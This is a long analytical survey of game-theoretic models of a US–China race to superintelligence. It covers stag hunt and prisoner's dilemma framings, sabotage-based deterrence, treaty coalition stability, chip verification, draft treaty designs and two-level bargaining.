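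In one of their own, much less reassuring examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival then goes ahead, and would stop only if it put China's chance below 10 percent. The example leaves out war, though. If going ahead also carried a 15 percent risk of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5 percent and stopping would be safer. So the disagreement depends on how likely a race is to cause a war, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

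### The size of the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make many of the same points about danger, and lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. As the table shows, racing alone is still worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, so both states still race and end up worse off.

Their other argument matters more because it concerns what the winner gets. A state may need to be far ahead to dominate a rival that also has advanced AI. A long lead is hard to keep because rivals can train their models on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself. AI companies generally stand at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level stops the best-resourced state attackers. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might produce a long lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controls the result.

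Arbel and Tokson give an example of how quickly knowledge spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. They acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those leads depend more on factories and manufacturing know-how than on ideas. Advanced AI needs chips and power as well as ideas, so it probably falls somewhere in between.

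Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but the change makes little difference. A state now gets 3 against a peaceful rival whether it races or not, and still does better by racing if the rival races. Its attack threshold, with racing in place of attack, is zero, so any chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice.

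The model counts the dangers of racing only when both states race, although a single reckless state can also lose control of its AI. Including that risk could have produced a stronger result. Subtracting another point from the payoff for racing alone lowers it to 2, which makes the game a stag hunt with a threshold of 50 percent. If the accident also harms the state that held back, that state's payoff falls to −1 and the threshold falls to 33 percent.

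Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, put the danger and the prize into one condition. Two equal states each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. A state that keeps the normal pace against an accelerating rival still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a rival at the normal pace is worthwhile when

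(0.5 − *x*) × (A − B) > *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 30 percent. Accelerating alone improves a state's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 16 and a stag hunt if it is above 16. A cost smaller than the prize can therefore make the game a stag hunt, because it has to exceed only the value of the better odds, which is always less than half the gap between first and second place.

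The threshold in the stag hunt is 1 − 16/*c*. When *c* is 20, a state races if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to race. If knowledge spreads so easily that second place is worth 60, better odds of winning are worth only 8, and the threshold rises to 60 percent. Doubts about how much more first place is worth than second can therefore make restraint much more robust, even if the danger stays the same.

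In this model, accelerating is always the best reply to an accelerating rival, because the danger is the same whether one state accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating state might add to the danger. If it added more than 16 in the example, a state would do better to let its rival accelerate alone.

They also let the states choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose that gradual progress gives the same payoff at either pace, and that both states accelerate for good once either does. A state that cheats then gets a head start for only one round, but its cheating makes AGI dangerous whenever AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a cost above 1.6 is enough to sustain restraint, compared with 16 in the single-round game. As with Fudenberg and Koh's firms, the threat deters cheating only if the other side detects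 it quickly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that risks which accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

The fullest treatment of a moratorium comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A pausing state takes every precaution, and its AI is certain to be safe if it wins. A racing state gains speed but has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Four other quantities matter:

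- **The capability gap, Δ**, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard. Racing against a pausing rival is equivalent to 0.15 on the same scale.
- **The winner's advantage, W**, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled AI, C**, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, and C has no upper limit.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ**, determines how sharply the gap decides the race. Near zero, the state that is ahead almost always wins.

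A state's expected payoff depends on how likely it is to win and how likely the winner's AI is to be safe. The state gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − W if its rival wins with a safe AI, and −C if the winner's AI is unsafe.

A simplified version for two equal states shows the logic. As an illustration, assume that a racing state always beats a pausing one. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so each expects 1 − W/2. A state that races alone expects 0.85 − 0.15C. Mutual pausing is therefore an equilibrium when

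C ≥ W ÷ 0.3 − 1.

If W is 1, C must reach about 2.33. If W is 0.7, about 1.33 is enough. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both cases, however large C is. A state that pauses against a racer loses for certain and runs the same 15 percent risk of disaster, so it may as well try to win. With W at 1 and C at 5, one state's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.50 | −0.75 |
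| **It races** | 0.10 | −0.33 |

This is a stag hunt with a threshold of 48 percent. When C is 3, the threshold is only 19 percent, so even modest suspicion would end a barely stable pause.

In the full model, a pausing state can still win. If σ is 0.1, it beats an equally capable racer 18 percent of the time, and because its AI is safe, pausing against a racer now reduces the danger. A high enough C therefore makes pausing the best reply even to a racer. Depending on which moves are stable, the states are in one of four "worlds":

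- In **Preemption**, both race, and no other outcome is stable. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In **Trust**, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- In **Subversion**, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In **Safe Harmony**, both pause, and no other outcome is stable.

The formulas give these ranges of C when W is 1 and σ is 0.1:

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
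|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| **0.1** | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| **0.2** | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion appears when the gap is large enough for the frontrunner to risk a pause. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard wins 12 percent of the time if both pause and 38 percent if only the laggard races. If it does not fear disaster enough, it races while the frontrunner pauses.

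Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly equal, but their formulas only partly support this. Racing remains possible up to a higher C at parity than at any other gap. However, the range of C over which racing is the *only* stable outcome is widest at a gap of about 0.13, where the laggard still has a good chance of overtaking.

More uncertainty makes pausing easier. At parity, raising the uncertainty σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the start of Trust from 1.6 to 0.8 and the start of Safe Harmony from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues attribute this to doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one wins.

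The "moratorium" has a similar problem, because it represents careful development rather than a ban. If both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence and gains the winner's advantage. If a real ban held and each state valued the resulting peace at 0.8, the simplified condition would fall from 2.33 to 0.33, so the model may understate the case for a ban.

The 15 percent figure is a rough average from expert surveys whose questions differ and do not isolate the effect of racing. The result depends heavily on this figure. In the simplified case with W at 1, C must reach 9 if racing carries a 5 percent risk, but only 0.67 if it carries a 30 percent risk. The result also depends on the assumption that a careful project carries no risk. If a careful project carried a 5 percent risk and racing 15 percent, C would have to reach 3.75.

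### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Besides racing or pausing, states can try to deter each other from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that they do this by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side will start a nuclear war it cannot survive. The threats range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. If the threats work, no state gains by racing, because its rivals would sabotage its project before it was complete.

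The nuclear comparison is weaker than the name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the 2025 investment model, includes a short formula for a nuclear first strike. It implies that a strike pays only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π,

where I is the cost of attacking, D the damage from retaliation and π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons first. With I at 10 and D at 1000, the prize must exceed 1020 if π is one half, and 9100 if it is one tenth. Fear of retaliation thus keeps the peace. After a state has won an AGI race, the loser may have no way to retaliate, so waiting is not safe. MAIM therefore has to move the punishment forward, to before the race is won.

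That makes timing important. In an example with invented numbers, a state would lose 100 if its rival dominated it. Sabotage would stop the rival's project half the time, but carries a 5 percent risk of a war in which the state would lose 500, an expected loss of 25. Early on, when the project has a 40 percent chance of leading to domination, sabotage saves 20 and is not worthwhile. Once the chance reaches 80 percent, sabotage saves 40 and the state attacks. The threat of sabotage is therefore credible only late in the project, which gives the rival a reason to hide or rush the last stage.

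For deterrence to work, a state must be able to see when a project is getting close. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies the key assumption that there is some level of progress outsiders can both detect and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether they can detect it. Satellites can see data centres but not better algorithms. Suppose that one large project in twenty is dangerous, and that spies correctly classify 90 percent of each kind. Only about a third of their alarms would be real, so a state that acted on all of them would attack about two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

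Sabotage may also achieve too little. A reader of Hendrycks's forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objected that cyberattacks disable data centres for days or weeks at most, and that there are dozens of large sites. If each attack delays the leader by two weeks, a state six months behind would need thirteen attacks to catch up. AI may make attacks more damaging, but it will also help defenders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if the defenders succeed, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them because it wrongly believed that a data centre held a dangerous project. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

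Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres while the AI project there looks harmless. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are also sceptical. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

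In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance, so states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the task is to make those threats less dangerous. This is a good answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world, but it does not answer the objection about detection, since a state that cannot tell dangerous projects from harmless ones will threaten the wrong ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead compare MAIM with an open race, and cannot say which is more likely to end in nuclear war.

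A state could also reduce the harm it would suffer from losing the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States build up its resilience and its defences against AI-enabled attack instead of trying to win the race or slow it. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this lowers W. If both states did this and W fell from 1 to 0.7, they could sustain a pause at a C of 1.33 instead of 2.33. Resilience might therefore help two states to pause even if they trusted each other no more than before.

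### Chosen payoffs, mistaken beliefs and missing states

Since nobody can measure these payoffs, modellers can easily choose ones that give the answer they want. Roussel and colleagues let C grow without limit but cap W at 1, so a catastrophe can be arbitrarily bad while defeat can never be worth less than 0. Many governments would not accept that cap. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treats defeat as worse than death. If W were 3, C would have to reach 9 before a pause was stable. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Dung is also an author of both other papers against racing that bear his name here, so the three are not independent.)

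In all of the model's conditions, W and C matter only through the ratio (1 + C) ÷ W, which compares how far catastrophe and defeat each fall below victory. In the simplified case, a pause is stable if the ratio is at least 3.3. Supporters and opponents of racing could argue directly about this ratio. A person who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction would set the ratio at 1, and would accept a pause only if racing carried at least a 50 percent risk of catastrophe.

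States also act on the risks they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose W is 1, C is 5, and racing carries a 15 percent risk, but both governments believe the risk is 5 percent. They think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so they race, each expecting a payoff of about 0.23. The true expected payoff for each is −0.33, whereas a pause would have given each 0.5. A modeller who puts the true risk into the table would wrongly predict that a pause was possible.

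Roussel and colleagues recognise that states act on their perceptions, and argue that losing control is coming to be seen as more harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But a poll on whether people worry about extinction mostly measures how *likely* they think it is, which the model fixes at 15 percent. Voters' fears are also not the same as a government's payoffs. Arbel and Tokson note that Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office.

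A state's beliefs about its rival matter as much as its beliefs about the risk. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a state determined to race would not do. Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That announcement came from a company, so it is only indirect evidence about the Chinese state.

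Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race may create one. This can happen in a stag hunt. Suppose the rival state races only if it thinks the chance of an American race is above 48 percent. A speech that raises its estimate from 40 to 60 percent would then lead it to race when it would otherwise have held back. In a prisoner's dilemma the speech would make no difference, because the rival would race anyway.

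Finally, two-state models leave out everyone else. Roussel and colleagues justify this by the concentration of computing power and talent in two countries, and expect that more players would make a pause harder. In the simplified case with W at 1, three equal states need a C of 3.4 to sustain a pause, compared with 2.3 for two, because each has a one-in-three chance of winning safely. Adding a third state has a larger effect on how much trust a pause requires. At a C of 5, a state facing one rival holds back if it thinks the rival is less than 48 percent likely to race, but a state facing two independent rivals must think each is less than about 20 percent likely to race.

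Even states that will never build superintelligence can affect the result. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there could change American and Chinese capabilities at once. Russia might see either country's project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. If the United States and China agreed to tolerate each other's projects, Russia could still attack one of them.

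## Model international bodies and agreements

Two states that agree to pause must still check whether the other has done so, and must deal with states that never signed. Governments usually give this work to an international body. A modeller can treat that body as another player with its own aims, such as fulfilling its mandate and protecting its budget and reputation, or as a mechanism, meaning a part of the game's rules that changes what states know and the payoffs from their moves.

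### Player or mechanism

The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox offers some support for both choices. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that the organisation's head, Marcelino Candau, failed to stop the campaign and worried that it would harm his reputation. He insisted that an American lead it, so that the United States would get the blame when it failed. A model without Candau as a player could not explain that appointment. But the member states had outvoted him, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine, and poor countries where the disease was still common paid most of the bill. Modelling the states alone was probably enough to predict whether the campaign would succeed.

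Many international bodies would choose differently from their members but cannot act without the members' consent, so they meet only one of the two conditions for being a separate player. If inspectors go only where the members send them, a modeller can leave the inspectors out as players and represent their work as faster detection of cheating.

An international body can also be a player for some moves and not others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a technical body whose director-general could tighten the limits on AI training immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so the director-general is a player only for that period.

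The same two states would appoint the director-general, could dismiss them, and would decide on a second term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accusing either state of cheating lowers the director-general's utility by 4, and that failing to report a violation that later comes to light lowers it by 10. The director-general then stays silent unless the chance that the violation will come to light is above 40 percent. This silence would not appear in a model that treats the body as a mechanism, because inspectors in such a model report whatever they find.

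### Why so few states join

No world government can force states to sign or keep a treaty. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member prefers to keep it and no outsider prefers to join. The economist Scott Barrett developed this idea for environmental treaties. His two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) both implied that such treaties achieve little.

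In a standard example, ten identical states each decide whether to restrain themselves. A state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives a benefit of 1 to each of the ten states, including itself. A state acting alone would lose 3.5 to gain 1, so it does not restrain itself. States first decide whether to join an agreement, and the members then choose whatever is best for them as a group.

| Members | What the members do | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
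|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | Restrain themselves | 0.5 | 4 |
| **5** | Restrain themselves | 1.5 | 5 |
| **10** | Restrain themselves | 6.5 | – |

Three members don't restrain themselves, because each one's restraint would lower its own payoff by 3.5 and bring the group only 3 in benefits. With four members, each one's restraint brings the group 4, so all four restrain themselves and each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5.

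If one of the four left, the other three would stop restraining themselves and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0, so it stays. A fifth state stays out because it gets 4 that way and would get only 1.5 by joining. The only stable agreement that achieves anything therefore has four members. All ten states would be better off with full cooperation, which is worth 6.5 to each, but any one could then get 9 by leaving.

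The four stay together because the agreement would end if any one of them left. In models where members can vary how much they do, the coalition does more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes as an implicit carrot and stick. The penalty for leaving is weak in a large coalition, because if one of ten members left, the other nine would still find restraint worthwhile.

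In this model, more states join an agreement when they have less to gain from full cooperation, so a broad agreement isn't necessarily valuable. If restraint costs 8.5 instead of 3.5, the stable coalition has nine members, but even full cooperation would be worth only 1.5 to each state. If restraint costs 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 8.5 to each state, but only two join.

A penalty on outsiders can change the result. The fifth state gives up 2.5 by joining, and so does the tenth, which would get 6.5 inside and 9 outside. Any penalty above 2.5 therefore makes joining worthwhile, and all ten states join. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined penalties with payments. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India had planned to produce more of these chemicals. It signed in 1992, as the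 treaty's trade rules shrank its potential market and members offered to help pay for the phase-out.

But the members must be willing to impose the penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may not be credible. Cutting off trade with a country that refuses to join also hurts the members, so they may prefer not to do it. Withholding the chips used for advanced AI is a better penalty than withholding most goods, because few countries can make them and a member that withholds them also slows a possible rival.

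### When one racing state is enough

The standard example assumes that each state's restraint does the same amount of good. That may be true for harms that add up, such as fraud committed with AI, but not for a superintelligence that escapes human control, because one such system would be enough to cause the full harm.

Suppose that every state would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and that a single racing state is certain to cause one. A state that holds back still loses 3.5. An agreement among four of the ten states, or even nine, now leaves its members worse off, because they each lose 3.5 and suffer the catastrophe anyway. To prevent the catastrophe, either all ten states must hold back or the members must stop those that don't.

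Universal restraint is at least stable once it exists. If nine states hold back, the tenth loses 3.5 by holding back too and 10 by racing. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) reached a similar result for a climate disaster that strikes at a known level of emissions. In one example, six players have €40 each, and unless they contribute €120 in total, each has a 90 percent chance of losing whatever it has left. A treaty in which everyone pays €20 leaves each player with €20. If one player leaves the treaty, the other five do best to pay only €84 in total, and the leaver must then either pay the missing €36 or risk the disaster. Either way, it can expect to end up with only €4, so it stays in the treaty.

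In the ten-state game, as in Barrett's, universal failure is also an equilibrium, because a state gains nothing by holding back if another is going to race. This is a ten-player stag hunt. A state facing one other should hold back if it thinks the other is less than 65 percent likely to race, but a state facing nine others that act independently should do so only if it thinks each is less than about 11 percent likely to race. A treaty can help by giving every state a reason to expect the others to hold back. In the experiment from which Barrett took his six-player game, the players could not communicate, and only half of the ten groups avoided the disaster.

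Barrett then made the danger point uncertain, and cooperation usually collapsed. Suppose the catastrophe still costs each of the ten states 10, but nobody knows how many racing states it takes, and any number from one to ten is equally likely. Each state that holds back now lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 to every state. These are the same payoffs as in the standard example, so four states join, six race, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. Barrett found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. For AI, this suggests that research into where the danger begins could do more for a treaty than further warnings about how bad the catastrophe would be.

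States may also disagree about the risk. Suppose nine are sure that any race would end in catastrophe, while the tenth thinks its own project carries only a 20 percent risk. The tenth expects to lose 2 by racing and 3.5 by holding back, so it races. The other nine could get it to hold back with a payment or a penalty of just over 1.5, far less than the 90 they expect to lose between them if it races. Paying is cheaper than fighting, but it gives other states a reason to pretend they aren't worried.

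Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, someone else would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else through access to AI infrastructure, security benefits and, if necessary, sanctions. That may be right, but the two governments would have to spend money and use their influence on third countries for as long as the agreement lasted.

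### How quickly cheating must come to light

Members of an international agreement have to monitor each other as well as outsiders. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. In an appendix, they examine when two powers would keep such an agreement.

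They set the value of mutual compliance at 1. Either side can cheat in secret. Once the other notices, it abandons the agreement too, and both race. Winning the race safely is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the cheat's chance of winning otherwise, cheating pays when

U × (1 − *p*) × *w* > 1.

Slow detection raises the cheat's chance of winning, *w*, because the cheat has longer to build a lead. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, so cheating is the better choice only if *w* is above 74 percent.

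To turn that into time, suppose that a cheat caught at once has an even chance of winning, and that each undetected month adds 4 percentage points. (The 4 points are invented.)

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning needed | Cheating pays if undetected for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 5% | 70% | More than 5 months |
| **1.5** | 10% | 74% | More than 6 months |
| **1.5** | 35% | Over 100% | It never pays |
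| **2** | 10% | 56% | More than 6 weeks |
| **2** | 33% | 75% | More than 6 months |
| **3** | 10% | 37% | Any time at all |

The value of winning matters most here. If a state thinks victory is worth three times as much as peace, even instant detection won't stop it, because an open race already looks better than the agreement. Greater fear of a catastrophe can compensate up to a point. Cheating never pays if *p* is above 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/U. That must be a slip, since it would mean that states need *less* fear to resist a bigger prize.)

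They acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, which makes cheating more tempting than their model implies. If losing the race is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the chance of winning needed to make cheating worthwhile in the main example falls from 74 to 61 percent, and the time available to detect cheating falls from six months to less than three.

False alarms are another problem, because in this model the agreement ends as soon as anyone detects cheating. If monitoring has a 2 percent chance of producing a false alarm each month, the agreement has only a 30 percent chance of lasting five years. More sensitive monitoring would detect cheating sooner but could easily produce more false alarms.

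A state might also tamper with the chips before installing them. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one new device in a thousand. That would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Random tests are therefore much better at stopping a large secret project than at preventing the theft of a single model, which might take only one altered chip.

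Chips that only report their past use leave both sides with large amounts of computing power, which they could turn to dangerous work overnight if the agreement failed. Chips that block forbidden work avoid this, but a state that bypassed the block would get a bigger lead, since its rival's chips would still be restricted. Aarne and Petrie don't settle which approach is more stable.

Someone must also control the rules built into the chips. In one design, the rules expire unless all the major powers sign an update. This prevents any power from rewriting the rules to hurt another, but new limits require the agreement of even the least worried government. Any power could also cause everyone's chips to lock down by refusing to sign. To prevent that, a smaller group of signatories could be allowed to extend the old rules. But if there were three powers and any two could grant an extension, two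 could still threaten to withhold it unless the third met their demands.

A state that is ahead also needs a reason to sign an agreement. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning and the main example's other numbers stay the same, it expects 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement. The state that is behind expects 0.27 from racing, so it could offer the leader a concession worth 0.1, and both would do better than by racing.

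### Three treaty designs

Proposals for AI treaties differ in who reports bad news, who can block action, and what happens to a state that leaves. Scher and colleagues' draft bans the largest training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which development stops only if auditors find an unacceptable risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how limits should end.

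| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a halt** | An audit finds unacceptable risk | Training above a fixed amount of computation, or banned research | Training above a fixed amount of computation |
| **Who decides** | National AI safety institutes | The United States and China, each with a veto | The parties, advised by a new organisation |
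| **Pressure on outsiders** | Mainly trade and shared benefits | No advanced AI chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | Diplomatic pressure to sign |
| **Duration** | Not fixed | Unlimited | Five years, then new terms, a two-year extension or termination |
| **Leaving** | Not specified | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up its large chip clusters | 4 months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |

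The conditional treaty requires the least of states while AI seems safe, which should make it easier to sign. Its weak point is the audit. Scholefield and colleagues note that a safety institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in depth, so other countries would have to accept its findings. In the standard example, a state that reports a dangerous model at home loses 3.5 by halting it and gains 1, while the other nine states gain 1 each and lose nothing. Every state therefore wants strict audits abroad and lenient ones at home. International inspectors would help, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest they might carry out the on-site inspections, but states would still have to enforce any pause.

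Scher and colleagues avoid most of these judgements by banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. They allow no more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. At half their maximum speed, 16 such chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone hiding 256 chips, which cost about $8 million at 2025 prices, could get there in three months. Completing a run a hundred times larger in the same time would take about 26,000 chips, costing $800 million. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of finding a very large secret project, but a run just over the limit would be much easier to hide.

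Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then in just over four years developers could do with 10^22 operations what now takes 10^24. If it falls sixfold each year, they could do so in about two and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is harder to monitor than chips.

The treaty's incentives are weakest between the two leading powers. Other states can request an inspection, but the United States and China must both approve it, so either can block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would still be evidence of cheating. Suppose one government thinks the other is 10 percent likely to be cheating, and that cheats refuse 90 percent of inspections while honest states, protecting military secrets, refuse 10 percent. A refusal would then raise its estimate to 50 percent. That government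 could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, an attack, none of which needs the other's approval. Between these two powers, the treaty therefore relies on much the same threats as deterrence by sabotage, though each has far better information about what the other is doing.

A state that withdraws from this agreement must remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. This rule discourages states from leaving, but it could also discourage them from joining. Suppose a state would gain 2 units by joining and staying, but lose 15 by joining and later leaving. If it sees a 20 percent chance that it will want to leave, it expects to lose 1.4 units on average by joining.

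Finke gives more weight to this worry. He assumes that some outsiders could still develop frontier AI and that members comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members should be able to respond before an outsider overtakes them. But a state can avoid the notice period by staying in the treaty and cheating. If secret work would go undetected for six months, a state that wants a head start would do better to cheat than to announce its withdrawal, whether the notice period is four months or twelve.

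The two drafts also give blocking power to different sides. Scher and colleagues' limits continue until the United States and China agree to relax them, so one cautious government can keep them in place. Under Finke's plan, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on conditions within five years, they can extend the agreement for two years or end it. He imagines 33 parties, made up of China and the members of NATO. If an extension needed the consent of all 33, and each was 98 percent likely to give it, the chance of an extension would be only 51 percent. Finke suggests that a smaller group of parties could take such decisions if unanimity seems too unlikely.

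Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, and none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and laboratories can spend the last year preparing to race. Conditions based on progress in safety fit the purpose better, but states will argue about whether they have been met. Some conditions would even reward bad behaviour. For example, if the limits ended after a long enough period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

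### Diplomacy in late 2026

No agreement of this kind is close. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, said that AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

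These declarations do not limit training or provide for inspections, so they do little to change what either state would gain by racing. The two governments have no agreement yet for the incident channel to protect, but the channel could help a future one last. In the earlier example, a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month left an agreement with a 30 percent chance of lasting five years. If the two governments could clear up three quarters of those alarms by talking, that chance would rise to 74 percent.

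Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*.

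The compact could attract many signatures without changing anything. In the standard example, a state would accept any obligation with a cost below 1 even without an agreement, because its own share of the benefit would exceed the cost. General promises of human oversight are probably of this kind. Independent checks could be more burdensome for a government, especially if foreigners carried them out in its leading laboratories, so a compact that included them might attract fewer members but reduce the risk more.

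## Join companies, governments and foreign rivals in one game

A government that negotiates over AI must also satisfy legislators, courts, voters and the laboratories that would have to slow down, and any of these can prevent it from keeping a promise it made sincerely. Most treaty models leave this out by treating each state as one player. A model that joins the domestic and foreign negotiations can show how a lawsuit in California might undermine an agreement with China, or how inspections in China might change what a laboratory does in San Francisco.

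### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called such a negotiation a two-level game. At the first level, governments bargain with each other. At the second, each government needs its own side to accept the result. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, but it need not involve a vote. A trade union, like a parliament, can defeat an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate with it. Both countries must accept the same terms, so if one changes them at home, the governments have to negotiate again.

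A government's "win-set" is the set of agreements that its own side would accept, and a deal is possible only if the two governments' win-sets overlap. Suppose two governments are dividing a benefit of 100. The first can get a deal accepted at home if it receives at least 30, and the second if it receives at least 40. The first can therefore receive anything from 30 to 60. If they settle on the midpoint of that range, the first gets 45 and the second gets 55.

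Now suppose the second government's legislature insists on at least 60. The first government can then receive only 30 to 40, and a deal at the midpoint gives it 35 and the second 65. The second government has gained 10 because its support at home is weak. But if its legislature insists on 75, no deal satisfies both sides and neither gets anything.

American negotiators used this kind of weakness to bargain over the Panama Canal Treaty, repeatedly warning Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the text. The other side can't easily check such a claim, so every government has a reason to exaggerate how difficult its legislature is.

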